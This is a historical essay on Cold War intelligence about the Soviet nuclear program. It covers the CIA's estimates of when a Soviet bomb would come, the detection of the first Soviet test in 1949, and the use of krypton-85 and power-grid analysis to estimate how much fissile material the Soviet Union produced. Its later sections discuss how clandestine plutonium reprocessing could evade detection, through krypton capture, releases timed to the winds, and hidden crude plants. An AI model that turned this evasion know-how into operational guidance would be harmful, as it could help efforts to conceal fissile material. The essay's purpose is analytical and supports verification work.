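A British agent later supplied monthly lists of shipments, box by box. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British and Americans knew as much as the Russians about the technical side of calcium production at Bitterfeld. They planned to sabotage the calcium by adding boron-10, the form of boron that absorbs neutrons most strongly, in amounts small enough to pass a chemical test. The US Atomic Energy Commission lent the boron-10. But the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent refused to put the larger amount needed into undistilled metal because he thought he would be caught. The plan ended when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

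### Why analysts still expected the bomb in 1953

While this evidence was coming in, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates hardly changed its official forecast, except to settle on a later date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast's successive versions.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
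| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| June 1, 1947 | January 1950 | None given | Lowenhaupt |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 | Steury |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Burr |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Steury |
| September 20, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Burr |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The last estimate in the table came three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced that the United States had detected it.

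The earliest date in the estimate, January 1950, came from a comparison with the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviet Union had enough uranium metal for only a very small reactor, like the one Fermi's team had started in December 1942. The United States had needed about 31 months to go from that reactor to its first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950.

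This method would have worked very well with the right starting point. The first Soviet research reactor started up in Moscow on December 25, 1946. Adding 31 months gives late July 1949, about a month before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, since espionage sped up the Soviet program and problems with the first reactor at Mayak delayed it.

The Bitterfeld orders contained a hint of when the Soviet reactor started. The specifications for calcium were based on theory alone in November 1946, but became much more realistic in February 1947 because Soviet scientists now had a working reactor. American analysts noticed the change but attributed it to tests on a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction. They estimated that the reactor started in mid- to late 1947, at least six months later than it did.

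Choosing the wrong starting point put the analysts' earliest date less than a year late. The other three years, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, came from delays they expected mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They estimated its reserves from prewar geological surveys, which showed no rich deposits.

The Soviet Union was short of uranium, but forced labor and imports made up for much of the shortage. By Medvedev's figures, the mines of Soviet Central Asia processed 176,000 tonnes of ore in 1947 to get enough concentrate for about 25 tonnes of metal, or one part in 7,000. In the early years, donkeys carried ore along mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Most of the uranium in the first reactor at Mayak came from stocks captured in Germany and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

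A uranium shortage was also more likely to limit the number of Soviet bombs than to delay the first one. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide. Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium, so this contained more than 400 tons of uranium, well over twice what the first reactor needed. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) raised the figure for Soviet reserves and allowed for a larger stockpile by 1955, but left the dates for the first bomb unchanged.

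Analysts also expected Western export controls to slow the program, and had heard that Soviet leaders were unhappy with its progress in the summer of 1947. Until at least 1950, they did not believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped it. British intelligence also relied on the uranium shortage, but forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was much closer to the actual date.

Burr writes that the estimating office failed to consider highly relevant reports, including those on Bitterfeld. Burr is right about how the office reached its conclusions, but its analysts had read the reports. In the June 1947 estimate, they wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but they rejected the idea because they thought the Soviet Union could not have enough uranium for them. Lowenhaupt says his section used the Bitterfeld data in its estimates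 throughout 1948 and 1949. When the calcium data conflicted with the geological estimate of Soviet uranium ore, the analysts trusted the geological estimate. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris, because none of them considered that the Soviet engineers might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be too low.

Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have trusted geological data more than reports from agents. The office also gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

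The calcium's purity was also a clue to the type of reactor. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities, so the very pure calcium suggested graphite. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody drew this conclusion. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, even in 1951 the CIA was tracking Soviet heavy water without knowing that the plutonium came from a graphite reactor.

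In October 1949, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional hearing that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months." He was comparing the Soviet test with mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the date they had called most probable, mid-1953.

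## Air sampling: the first Soviet test and krypton-85

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. The United States learned of the test because a weather plane flew through the debris over the North Pacific five days later. At the time, the official forecast still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Analysts could tell from debris samples that a bomb had exploded, roughly when, and what was in it, but not how many more the Soviet Union could build. To estimate that, British and American intelligence used krypton-85, which escapes when a plant extracts plutonium, whether or not anyone tests a bomb.

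### Preparing for a test that nobody expected

Near the end of the Second World War, American planes sampled the air over Germany for radioactive xenon, a product of fission, according to Schoeppner. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the military could detect a distant Soviet test, but it could not. This account comes from *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three of the Naval Research Laboratory scientists who then worked on the problem. General Groves and Robert Oppenheimer thought at the time that the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb. That September the Army gave the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions to its air arm, which became the Air Force two days later. A new Air Force office, AFOAT-1, ran the program.

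An explosion in the open air vaporizes the bomb, and the vapor condenses into fine radioactive particles that drift with the wind. At the latitudes of the Soviet Union the wind blows mostly from the west, typically at around 10 meters per second, or about 860 kilometers a day. Debris from Central Asia would therefore reach the Pacific within about a week, and American planes could collect it without entering Soviet airspace.

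The Air Force tried out the method during American bomb tests at Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands, in the spring of 1948. Northrup and Rock, in *The Detection of Joe 1*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, describe how planes collected debris on filter papers mounted outside the aircraft. The papers were of a type made to protect people from chemical weapons. ("Joe 1" was the American name for the first Soviet test.)

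AFOAT-1 struggled to get money for a program to detect a Soviet test that seemed years away. It asked for about $30 million, and officials cut the request to $12 million and then to $6 million. A committee under Oppenheimer refused to fund more work on detecting explosions by sound because it thought the method had little promise at long range.

By the summer of 1949, WB-29s, weather versions of the B-29 bomber, were carrying the filters on regular flights over the North Pacific and the Arctic. Every three hours the crews had to depressurize the plane so that someone could put a fresh paper in the sampler, but the Air Force did not tell them what the filters were for.

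### Alert 112

On September 3 one of these planes flew from Misawa, in Japan, to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Technicians there held a Geiger counter to a paper that had spent three hours in the air at 18,000 feet, and measured 85 counts a minute. A second paper from the same flight gave 153.

AFOAT-1 had lowered the alert threshold from 100 counts a minute to 50 only a month earlier, on August 1. Under the old rule the first paper would not have caused an alert, although the second would have.

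This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to Burr. Northrup and Rock write that some of the planes also caused confusion because they still carried contamination from the tests at Eniwetok. The staff in Washington therefore had good reason to expect another false alarm. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

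They spent the Labor Day weekend following how fast the radioactivity on the first paper faded. This was a useful clue because the radioactivity of a fresh mixture of fission products falls roughly as t<sup>−1.2</sup>, where t is the time since the explosion. If the debris is five days old, one more day reduces its radioactivity by a factor of

(6/5)<sup>−1.2</sup> ≈ 0.80,

a fall of 20 percent. If it is 30 days old, the fall over the next day is only about 4 percent. Most of the natural radioactivity that a filter collects disappears much faster than either. As the measurements came in, the staff became more and more certain that the air contained fresh fission products.

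The Air Force then sent out every plane it could. Between September 3 and 16 it flew 92 special flights, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Of these, 167 gave more than 1,000 counts a minute. The debris was heading for Scotland, so the US government told the British, who sent up their own planes and found the debris. The next routine British sampling flight was not due until September 14 and might have missed it.

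By September 9 the CIA's director had told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report that the National Security Archive has published. The budget dispute continued. A review panel had recommended cutting the detection program's budget to $1.7 million less than the program had already committed, and by September 16 the Defense Department's research board had ordered the program to stop spending. While making its first real detection, AFOAT-1 had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

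### Rain on an aluminum roof

The Navy had a much cheaper method, which was to collect rainwater. In early 1948 its scientists noticed that a radiation detector on the roof of their Washington laboratory gave higher readings when it rained. Rain washes radioactive particles out of a large volume of air, so a tank of rainwater can hold far more debris than a filter paper.

The particles were hard to get out of the water. Luther Lockhart, a chemist at the laboratory, found a method at Washington's water treatment plant, where workers added aluminum sulfate to the reservoir. The chemical formed soft clumps that sank and took silt with them. The Navy chemists expected the same treatment to collect radioactive particles and eventually concentrate them ten-million-fold.

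Lockhart tested this in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He obtained 5 gallons of sludge from 2,500 gallons of old rainwater, and the sludge contained fission products in the right proportions to have come from the Eniwetok tests. The Navy classified the report Top Secret, and for a time Lockhart and his co-author, Irving Blifford, could not read it because they did not have Top Secret clearance.

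In July 1948, another chemist collected pond water on Kodiak Island in Alaska and on Shemya, at the western end of the Aleutian Islands. He found no fission products in it. The Navy concluded that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air in the previous several years. The samples were reasonable evidence against an earlier secret test, but they came from only two places and could not rule one out.

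The rain also had to be caught on a clean surface. Even after janitors scrubbed the laboratory's roof, the next rain washed off debris from American tests. The Navy therefore built new corrugated aluminum roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and on Kodiak, with gutters leading to tanks. Both were ready by April 1949.

The Navy asked for $80,000 to build a network of these stations, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. Critics objected that a rain station was useless unless rain fell on it at the right time. Rain did fall on the Kodiak station at the right time, and the detector there gave a strong signal between September 6 and 12, 1949. An air monitor in Washington picked up debris on September 10. Rain from Kodiak yielded samples with tens of thousands of counts a minute.

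Friedman and colleagues contrast these with an Air Force filter paper that gave only a few counts a minute. That comparison favors their own project, since many of the Air Force's later papers gave over 1,000. But their evidence does suggest that the rain stations would have detected the test without the planes, though some days later. The planes could also follow the cloud, while the rain provided enough material for difficult chemistry.

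### Dating the explosion and finding plutonium

Fission produces many radioactive isotopes at once, and they decay at different rates. Chemists can work out when the fission happened by comparing two of them. For two isotopes with half-lives T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, the ratio of their radioactivity changes with time t as

r(t) = r(0) × 2<sup>−t(1/T<sub>1</sub> − 1/T<sub>2</sub>)</sup>.

The starting ratio r(0) is known from American tests. Cerium-141 and cerium-144, which the Navy had measured in the Virgin Islands, make a simple example, since their half-lives are about 32.5 and 285 days. Their ratio halves every

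1 ÷ (1/32.5 − 1/285) ≈ 37 days.

The ratio of the two cerium isotopes falls by about a fifth in 12 days. A 5 percent error in measuring it would shift the estimated date of the explosion by less than three days. Because both isotopes are the same element, neither rain nor laboratory chemistry changes the ratio much.

Several groups dated the explosion separately, and their answers agreed well with the true date of August 29.

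| Who made the estimate | Evidence | Date of the explosion | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Isotope ratios in fallout | Probably not before August 24 | Friedman and colleagues |
| AFOAT-1 | Laboratory analyses of the debris | August 27 to 30 | Burr |
| US Weather Bureau | Winds, traced backward from the samples | August 27 to 29 | Burr |
| Later review | Faint sound waves in the records of two stations | To within about 10 minutes | Burr |

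At first nobody found any sign of the explosion in the sound records. When analysts reexamined the records, they found faint signals, which they used to place the test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and to estimate its force as equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer's committee had thought the acoustic method unpromising, and it was worse than air sampling at detecting a test, though much better at locating one.

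The debris also contained clues to the bomb's design. Tracerlab, the Air Force's contractor, found neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. To estimate how much uranium this implied, Tracerlab needed a comparison sample, which Los Alamos made over the weekend of September 10. The result pointed to a large amount of ordinary uranium in the bomb. AFOAT-1 concluded that this uranium formed the tamper, a heavy layer that holds the core together slightly longer and reflects neutrons back into it.

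To identify the material in the core, analysts looked for plutonium, because a bomb splits only part of its plutonium and scatters the rest. The Navy chemists separated a tiny amount from the Kodiak rain, enough to give about 10 counts a minute of alpha particles, which plutonium emits as it decays. A colleague measured the tracks these particles left in photographic emulsion, and their lengths matched those of alpha particles from plutonium.

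Plutonium in debris does not quite prove that a bomb had a plutonium core, because neptunium-239 from a uranium tamper also decays into plutonium. The fission products provide a separate check, because plutonium and uranium-235 yield them in different proportions. Plutonium produces several times as much ruthenium-106, for instance. By September 19 AFOAT-1 had concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb. A chemist in California later confirmed that the plutonium from Kodiak had the isotopic composition expected from an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

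A panel that included Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence and thought the other explanations unlikely. Officials wanted a few more days for chemical analysis before telling the public, but on September 23 the White House heard that a rumor of the test was about to reach the press and released the president's statement at once. In the statement, *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, Truman (1949) said that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed, but he did not explain how the government knew about the test.

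Burr writes that the Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they had not known that the United States was watching for tests. They soon learned from spies at the British embassy in Washington how it had detected theirs. The finding that the bomb contained plutonium stayed Top Secret for more than a dozen years, although Sumner Pike, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, casually mentioned it in a speech at a hotel banquet that October. Reporters were present, but none seems to have noticed.

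### Why krypton-85 escapes

A country that made plutonium without testing a bomb would leave no debris of this kind. It would still have to dissolve used reactor fuel, which contains gases as well as plutonium.

Xenon doesn't help here because its radioactive isotopes have half-lives of a few days or less, so they have decayed by the time workers open the fuel. Iodine-131 lasts a little longer, with a half-life of eight days, but filters can trap it and rain washes it out of the air.

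Krypton-85 avoids all these problems. Its half-life of 10.8 years is long enough for it to survive fuel storage and travel around the world. It is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary chemical filters do not trap it and rain does not remove it. Fuel containing 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, about enough for a bomb, also contains about 7.5 grams of krypton-85. In normal operation, a plant releases essentially all of the krypton but less than a milligram of the plutonium.

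Nearly all krypton-85 also comes from people splitting atoms, so a large release has few innocent explanations. A data center's heat is less informative because it is much the same whatever the chips are calculating.

A plant could capture the krypton by cooling its exhaust until the gas turns liquid. This is the most developed method, and it can remove 99 percent or more. But it also collects ozone, which can explode, and an accident could release the stored krypton all at once. The equipment might also slow down the plant. Regulators do not require capture, since the radiation dose to people downwind is low, and Schoeppner knows of no working plant that uses it. A government determined to hide its plutonium might accept these drawbacks, so a lack of krypton is weaker evidence than its presence.

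The amount of krypton released per kilogram of plutonium follows from the physics. Scientists measure radioactivity in becquerels, or decays per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion of them. In a production reactor, splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 yields about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium, according to Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985). A kilogram of plutonium therefore requires about 1.1 kilograms of uranium-235, or 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> fissions. About 0.28 percent of these leave an atom of krypton-85, and each such atom has a chance of about 2.0 × 10<sup>−9</sup> of decaying in any second. Multiplying gives

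2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> × 0.0028 × 2.0 × 10<sup>−9</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> becquerels,

or 16 terabecquerels. Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, gives the same figure as the minimum for weapons-grade plutonium before any of the krypton decays. Fuel that stays longer in the reactor contains more krypton per kilogram of plutonium, and fuel that waits years before reprocessing contains less.

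### Sampling from Hanford to the U-2

As part of this work, Hanford deliberately released radioactive gases in 1949. In Operation Green Run, the plant released a mixture that included a large amount of iodine-131, and in Operation Bluenose it released krypton-85. Because the scientists knew what the plant had released, they could compare it with what their instruments detected and judge what a similar reading near the Soviet Union would mean.

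Britain then sent Canberra bombers, modified for long flights and some flying from Australia, to collect air over the Soviet Union in an operation later known as Music Programme. A compressor in the bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, forced the samples into pressure bottles, which went back to Britain for analysis. The planes usually flew above 6 kilometers. Surface air takes about a week to mix up to that height, so a sample taken there contains krypton from many places and dates. A recent release from one plant could have dominated a sample taken close to the ground.

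The countries ended Music Programme in 1958, when they decided that the Soviet Union already had enough weapons to carry out almost any war plan. The Royal Air Force, and later American U-2s, kept making similar flights well into the 1960s. The United States also set up sampling equipment at its consulates and other buildings abroad.

Even with the flights, American analysts could not determine how much plutonium the Soviet Union had. By the early 1960s, they had identified two main plutonium sites, near Kyshtym and Tomsk, but the evidence still supported different estimates of total output, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American estimate from that time.

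### Calculating a plutonium stockpile from the air

Krypton-85 leaves the atmosphere only by decaying. Over a year, the change in the amount in the air, ΔA, therefore equals the releases, R, minus the decay:

ΔA = R − λA, so R = ΔA + λA.

A is the average amount in the air during the year, and λ is the fraction that decays each year, ln 2 ÷ 10.8, or about 6.4 percent. Subtracting the releases from known plants and bomb tests leaves the releases from unknown plants.

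To find A, scientists measure the krypton-85 in a cubic meter of air and multiply by the volume of the atmosphere, which would be about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic meters if all of it were at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. In 2010 the average was about 1.33 becquerels per cubic meter. That gives 5.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> becquerels, or 5,300 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is 1,000 terabecquerels), which is close to Schoeppner's total of about 5,500 for the 2010s.

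The following example uses invented amounts, of a size that would have been plausible in the 1960s.

| Step | Petabecquerels (illustrative) |
| --- | --- |
| Krypton-85 in the air on January 1 | 1,000 |
| Krypton-85 in the air on December 31 | 1,100 |
| Increase during the year | 100 |
| Decay during the year, 6.4 percent of the average of 1,050 | 67 |
| Total releases | 167 |
| Known Western releases and bomb tests | 87 |
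| Remainder, assumed to be Soviet | 80 |

Eighty petabecquerels is 80,000 terabecquerels. At 16 terabecquerels per kilogram, the Soviet plants would have separated

80,000 ÷ 16 = 5,000 kilograms of plutonium,

or 5 tonnes in the year. Adding up the years gives the total stockpile, before losses.

Small errors have a large effect on this calculation because it takes the difference between large numbers. If the reading on December 31 is 1 percent too high, it adds 11 petabecquerels to the increase and raises the Soviet share by about 700 kilograms of plutonium, or 14 percent. Totals over several decades are more reliable than estimates for a single year because an error in one year's reading largely cancels in the next.

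### The estimates of the 1980s

The US government kept its krypton-based estimates of Soviet plutonium secret, but university researchers could make their own. They did not need samples from the Soviet Union because krypton mixes thoroughly in the atmosphere. The physicists David Albright, Barbara Levi and Frank von Hippel, who wrote the Scientific American article, used measurements that German scientists at Freiburg had published. They found that by 1984 the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States, and concluded that the two countries' stockpiles of weapons plutonium were comparable. They estimated the American stockpile at about 100 tonnes.

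The same three published a fuller study at Princeton University in 1986. *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the balance for the end of 1983, with some later adjustments. It uses the curie, an older unit equal to 37 billion becquerels, and corrects the total for decay.

| Source of krypton-85 up to the end of 1983 | Million curies |
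| --- | --- |
| All releases into the atmosphere | 144.8 |
| Reprocessing in the United States | 47.4 |
| Reprocessing in Britain | 18.5 |
| Reprocessing in France | 12.3 |
| Reprocessing in the rest of Western Europe and Japan | 1.7 |
| Leaks from fuel outside communist countries | 0.7 |
| Nuclear weapon tests in all countries | 5.0 |
| Remainder, from communist countries | 59.2 ± 10 |
| China, and Soviet reprocessing for other purposes | 12.0 |
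| Soviet reprocessing for weapons | 47.2 ± 10 |

The last figure equals about 1.75 million terabecquerels. Dividing it by 16 gives 109,000 kilograms (109 tonnes), consistent with the published estimate of 110 ± 25 tonnes.

The margin of 10 million curies is 7 percent of all the krypton released, but 21 percent of the Soviet military share. SIPRI also assumed some of the amounts it subtracted, including 9 million curies from Soviet power, research and submarine fuel. If the true amount was half that, the weapons program made about 10 tonnes more plutonium than estimated. The method also assumes that Soviet production reactors used their fuel much as American ones did.

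Government analysts believed they could do much better and reach an accuracy of 5 percent. SIPRI doubts this. The analysts had better samples and probably better information about American and British releases, but they faced the same uncertainty about how the Soviet reactors ran and how much civilian fuel the Soviet Union had reprocessed.

Estimates based on the reactors provide a check on the krypton figures. Anatoliy Diakov, a Russian expert, calculated in 1995 that the 13 Soviet production reactors had made about 150 tonnes of plutonium over their whole history. He soon reduced this to 125 tonnes, partly to allow for repairs and partly because some of the reactors' power came from highly enriched fuel. SIPRI accepted only some of these corrections and arrived at 145 tonnes. It also made an estimate from the krypton figure for 1983, adding unprocessed fuel and later production, and got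 about 148 tonnes by the end of 1994.

This agreement is encouraging, but both methods have wide margins of error, and SIPRI's final figure was 145 tonnes, plus or minus 25. The main advantage of the krypton method was that it limited how much the estimate could depend on guesses about the reactors. Cochran and Norris raised their reactor-based estimate from 116 to 171 tonnes within two years, largely because they changed their assumption about how hard the reactors had run.

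A krypton total also leaves out plutonium in stored fuel, because it covers only plutonium that a plant has already separated. It does not show how much plutonium the plants and bomb factories lost as waste.

### Why krypton is harder to use today

In the 1950s the air held little krypton-85, so a new source stood out. Since then, civilian plants have released far more than the bomb programs did. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, estimate that the French plant at La Hague alone released 226,000 terabecquerels in 2010. A secret plant separating 8 kilograms of plutonium a year would release about 128 terabecquerels, nearly 1,800 times less.

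The krypton from a small plant becomes undetectable against this background within a few hundred kilometers. The area where it can be detected depends on how fast the plant works, as these figures from Schoeppner show for a plant that releases krypton every day.

| Plutonium separated | Time to make 8 kilograms | Detectable area today | Detectable area 30 years after all known releases stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
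| 22 grams a day | One year | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |
| 270 grams a day | One month | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| 1,100 grams a day | One week | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |

A network of fixed stations covering a large region would cost too much because the stations would have to be so close together. An operator could also use weather forecasts to release the gas when the wind was blowing away from the stations. Schoeppner therefore proposes that aircraft or drones take samples at random places, chosen that morning or the day before.

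If the detectable area is a fraction f of the region, the chance of finding the plant with n random samples is

p = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

For a region of 10 million square kilometers, about the size of China or the United States, a plant making 8 kilograms a month has f = 23,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0023. A 90 percent chance of detection takes about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day over the month the plant needs to make enough for a bomb.

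Schoeppner's own figure is higher, about 50 a day. The detectable area ranges from half to twice the typical size depending on the place, and small areas add more samples than large ones save. This probably explains part of the difference. Detecting a plant that takes a year to make 8 kilograms would require about 150 samples a day. With only 50, the chance of detecting it before it had enough for a bomb would be about even.

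A standard laboratory instrument can analyze two to six samples a day, so analyzing 50 samples in one day would take 9 to 25 instruments. Newer detectors that use lasers to trap and count single atoms would need only one or two liters of air instead of 200, which would make it practical for small drones to collect the samples.

These averages also obscure large regional differences. Schoeppner and colleagues calculated that releases from known plants regularly raised krypton levels by more than 10 percent over about 40 percent of the world's land in 2010. In much of Europe, this variation would almost completely mask a secret plant. A simulated plant on the American Great Plains was also hard to detect, because strong, steady winds diluted its gas. North Korea is small enough that two or three random samples a day would be enough to monitor it.

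If countries stopped reprocessing, the background would shrink, and inspectors would need about 60 percent fewer samples after 10 years and about 90 percent fewer after 30. Operators could help sooner by publishing when they release krypton, so that inspectors could subtract it. Britain was already closing its plants at Sellafield when Schoeppner wrote in 2018, but France and Russia were still reprocessing.

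By comparison, a bomb test is still fairly easy to detect. Xenon from an explosion decays within days or weeks and leaves little background, so about 40 stations around the world can monitor for it.

Inspectors have few ways other than krypton to detect a small secret plant. One design study from Oak Ridge suggested that a country could put a crude reprocessing plant inside an existing winery or dairy in four to six months. Such a plant might separate 8 kilograms of plutonium a week, and satellite images would show only an ordinary industrial building. A reactor to supply its used fuel would be much harder to hide, but the country would not need one if it bought or diverted used fuel from elsewhere.

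Krypton-85 measurements could not be used to estimate enriched uranium, because enrichment does not split atoms and so releases no krypton-85. This was a serious gap. In 1985 Scientific American estimated that the United States had at least 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, at least five times the weight of its plutonium, but found no public evidence for estimating the Soviet uranium stockpile. American intelligence had been trying since the 1950s to estimate Soviet enrichment from the electricity that the diffusion plants used.

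## The Urals enrichment plant: estimating output from its power supply

In April 1959 Charles Reeves, an engineer working for the CIA, estimated how much power was reaching the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, starting from a censored photograph in a Soviet magazine. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane later showed that his figure was only about 10 percent too high.

American analysts still could not reliably estimate how much enriched uranium the plant made. They also missed the Soviet Union's move to centrifuges, which use very little power.

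### The photograph in Ogonyok

Reeves had once directed the flow of electricity around Boston from a control room. At the CIA, he collected data on the power stations and lines near Soviet atomic sites. Economists elsewhere in the agency tried instead to estimate all the electricity generated in a region and subtract what ordinary customers used. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recalls that managers doubted either method would ever work.

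The power network in the Urals was especially difficult to study. Censors checked everything that Soviet journals printed about electricity there, and foreigners could visit only a few cities. The CIA had only two serious accounts of the whole network, both written for the German general staff in 1944. Reeves wanted to know how much power went to three places: Verkh-Neyvinsk, the plutonium complex near Kyshtym, and a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know.

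In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a popular illustrated magazine. The picture showed the room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers controlled the Urals grid. On the wall was a diagram of the power stations, the lines, and the substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off the edges of the diagram. Reeves had never seen a Russian control room and did not know what the symbols meant. A dot could have been a generator, a transformer or a switch. Lowenhaupt kept urging him to try to read the diagram anyway.

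Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station on the Kama River, because its lines were connected the same way as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He could then follow its lines to other stations.

| What the picture showed | What Reeves compared it with | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A very long panel with distinctive line connections | A diagram in a trade journal | Kama hydroelectric station |
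| A panel where lines from Kama met a line from the east | Published reports of lines built in 1955–57 | South Substation, serving Sverdlovsk |
| A panel with eight generator symbols | A British delegation's visit in 1957 and a diagram on a journal's back cover | South Urals power station |
| A panel with five generator symbols | The same British visit | Mid-Urals power station |
| A panel with nine generator symbols | A mention of "turbogenerator No. 9" in a Soviet book | Nizhnyaya Tura power station |

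These matches showed that north was roughly to the left and east toward the top. They also suggested where the atomic sites were, since the diagram had large substations in three places where no city needed one.

Reeves needed three more months to understand the rest of the picture and another two to work out what it implied. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also found another copy of the *Ogonyok* picture that showed slightly more of the top of the diagram. From this he inferred that Verkh-Neyvinsk had a substation for 220-kilovolt lines, the heaviest type on most of the grid.

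### A line 102 miles long

The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. Reeves could not place South Substation to within 20 miles, and he had to consider that the name might be a cover for the substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

Balloon photographs settled that question. The United States had let camera balloons drift across the Soviet Union and recovered some of them. One photograph showed the path of the lines from Kama through the forest, much farther south than Reeves expected. South Substation therefore had to be south of Sverdlovsk, whereas Verkh-Neyvinsk is north of the city.

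Reeves found the missing line in a book that the Soviets published in late 1958 to celebrate 40 years of electric power in the Urals. According to the book, the first line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long and went into service in August 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk.

Coordinates in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) support his conclusion. Verkh-Neyvinsk is about 94 miles in a straight line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station and South Substation is about 133 miles, so a 102-mile line could reach Verkh-Neyvinsk but not South Substation. The censors had let the line's length through, perhaps because it seemed harmless without the true destination.

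Reeves then compared the lengths of other lines with the quarterly or annual mileage reported in the Soviet press, and could account for all of it. Another balloon, recovered from the water in Iceland, had photographed the 220-kilovolt route bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply the two atomic sites. Three 220-kilovolt lines and seven 110-kilovolt lines served Verkh-Neyvinsk.

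Reeves knew how much the stations could generate and where else their lines went, so he could estimate how much power was left for each atomic site. This works because the power flowing into any junction equals the power flowing out, apart from small losses. Counting lines does not give the power directly, because a line can carry much less than its limit.

| Site | Reeves's estimate, April 1959 | What the U-2 found in July 1959 |
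| --- | --- | --- |
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, enriched uranium | 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent | The estimate was about 10 percent too high |
| Kyshtym, plutonium | 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent | Clouds covered the site |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose unknown | Up to 100 megawatts | A site for making and storing nuclear weapons |

Reeves's estimate was 10 percent too high, so the true supply at Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 910 megawatts, well within his margin of error. The U-2 photographs also showed that the dots nearest the lines on the substation panels were switches, so Reeves had been right not to estimate the power by treating them as transformers.

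Verkh-Neyvinsk alone took roughly a seventh of the Urals' generating capacity, which was about 6,500 megawatts by 1961. This was a larger share than Oak Ridge had taken of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity during the war. But analysts could not identify every user from the power lines. The National Photographic Interpretation Center searched satellite photographs of the region south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain the area's large power supply and found none, though clouds hid much of the ground. Near Arti, two probable power lines disappeared under the clouds, and no map showed any industry there that would need them.

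### What the U-2 added at Tomsk

The U-2 had already photographed a second diffusion plant, near Tomsk in Siberia, in August 1957. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt describes how he chose where to send the plane. He needed a precise location because the best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide and the plane lacked the range to search for the plant.

He had very little evidence. A blacksmith who had worked in Tomsk reported that local people joked about calling it "Atomsk." Another witness described a secret enterprise there but had a poor memory and seemed mentally ill. The best account came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor north of the city. In the spring of 1949, the tailor saw 12,000 prisoners pass through a camp's baths within eight days and go to work in a fenced area nearby. His supervisor told him the fenced area was to be an atomic plant.

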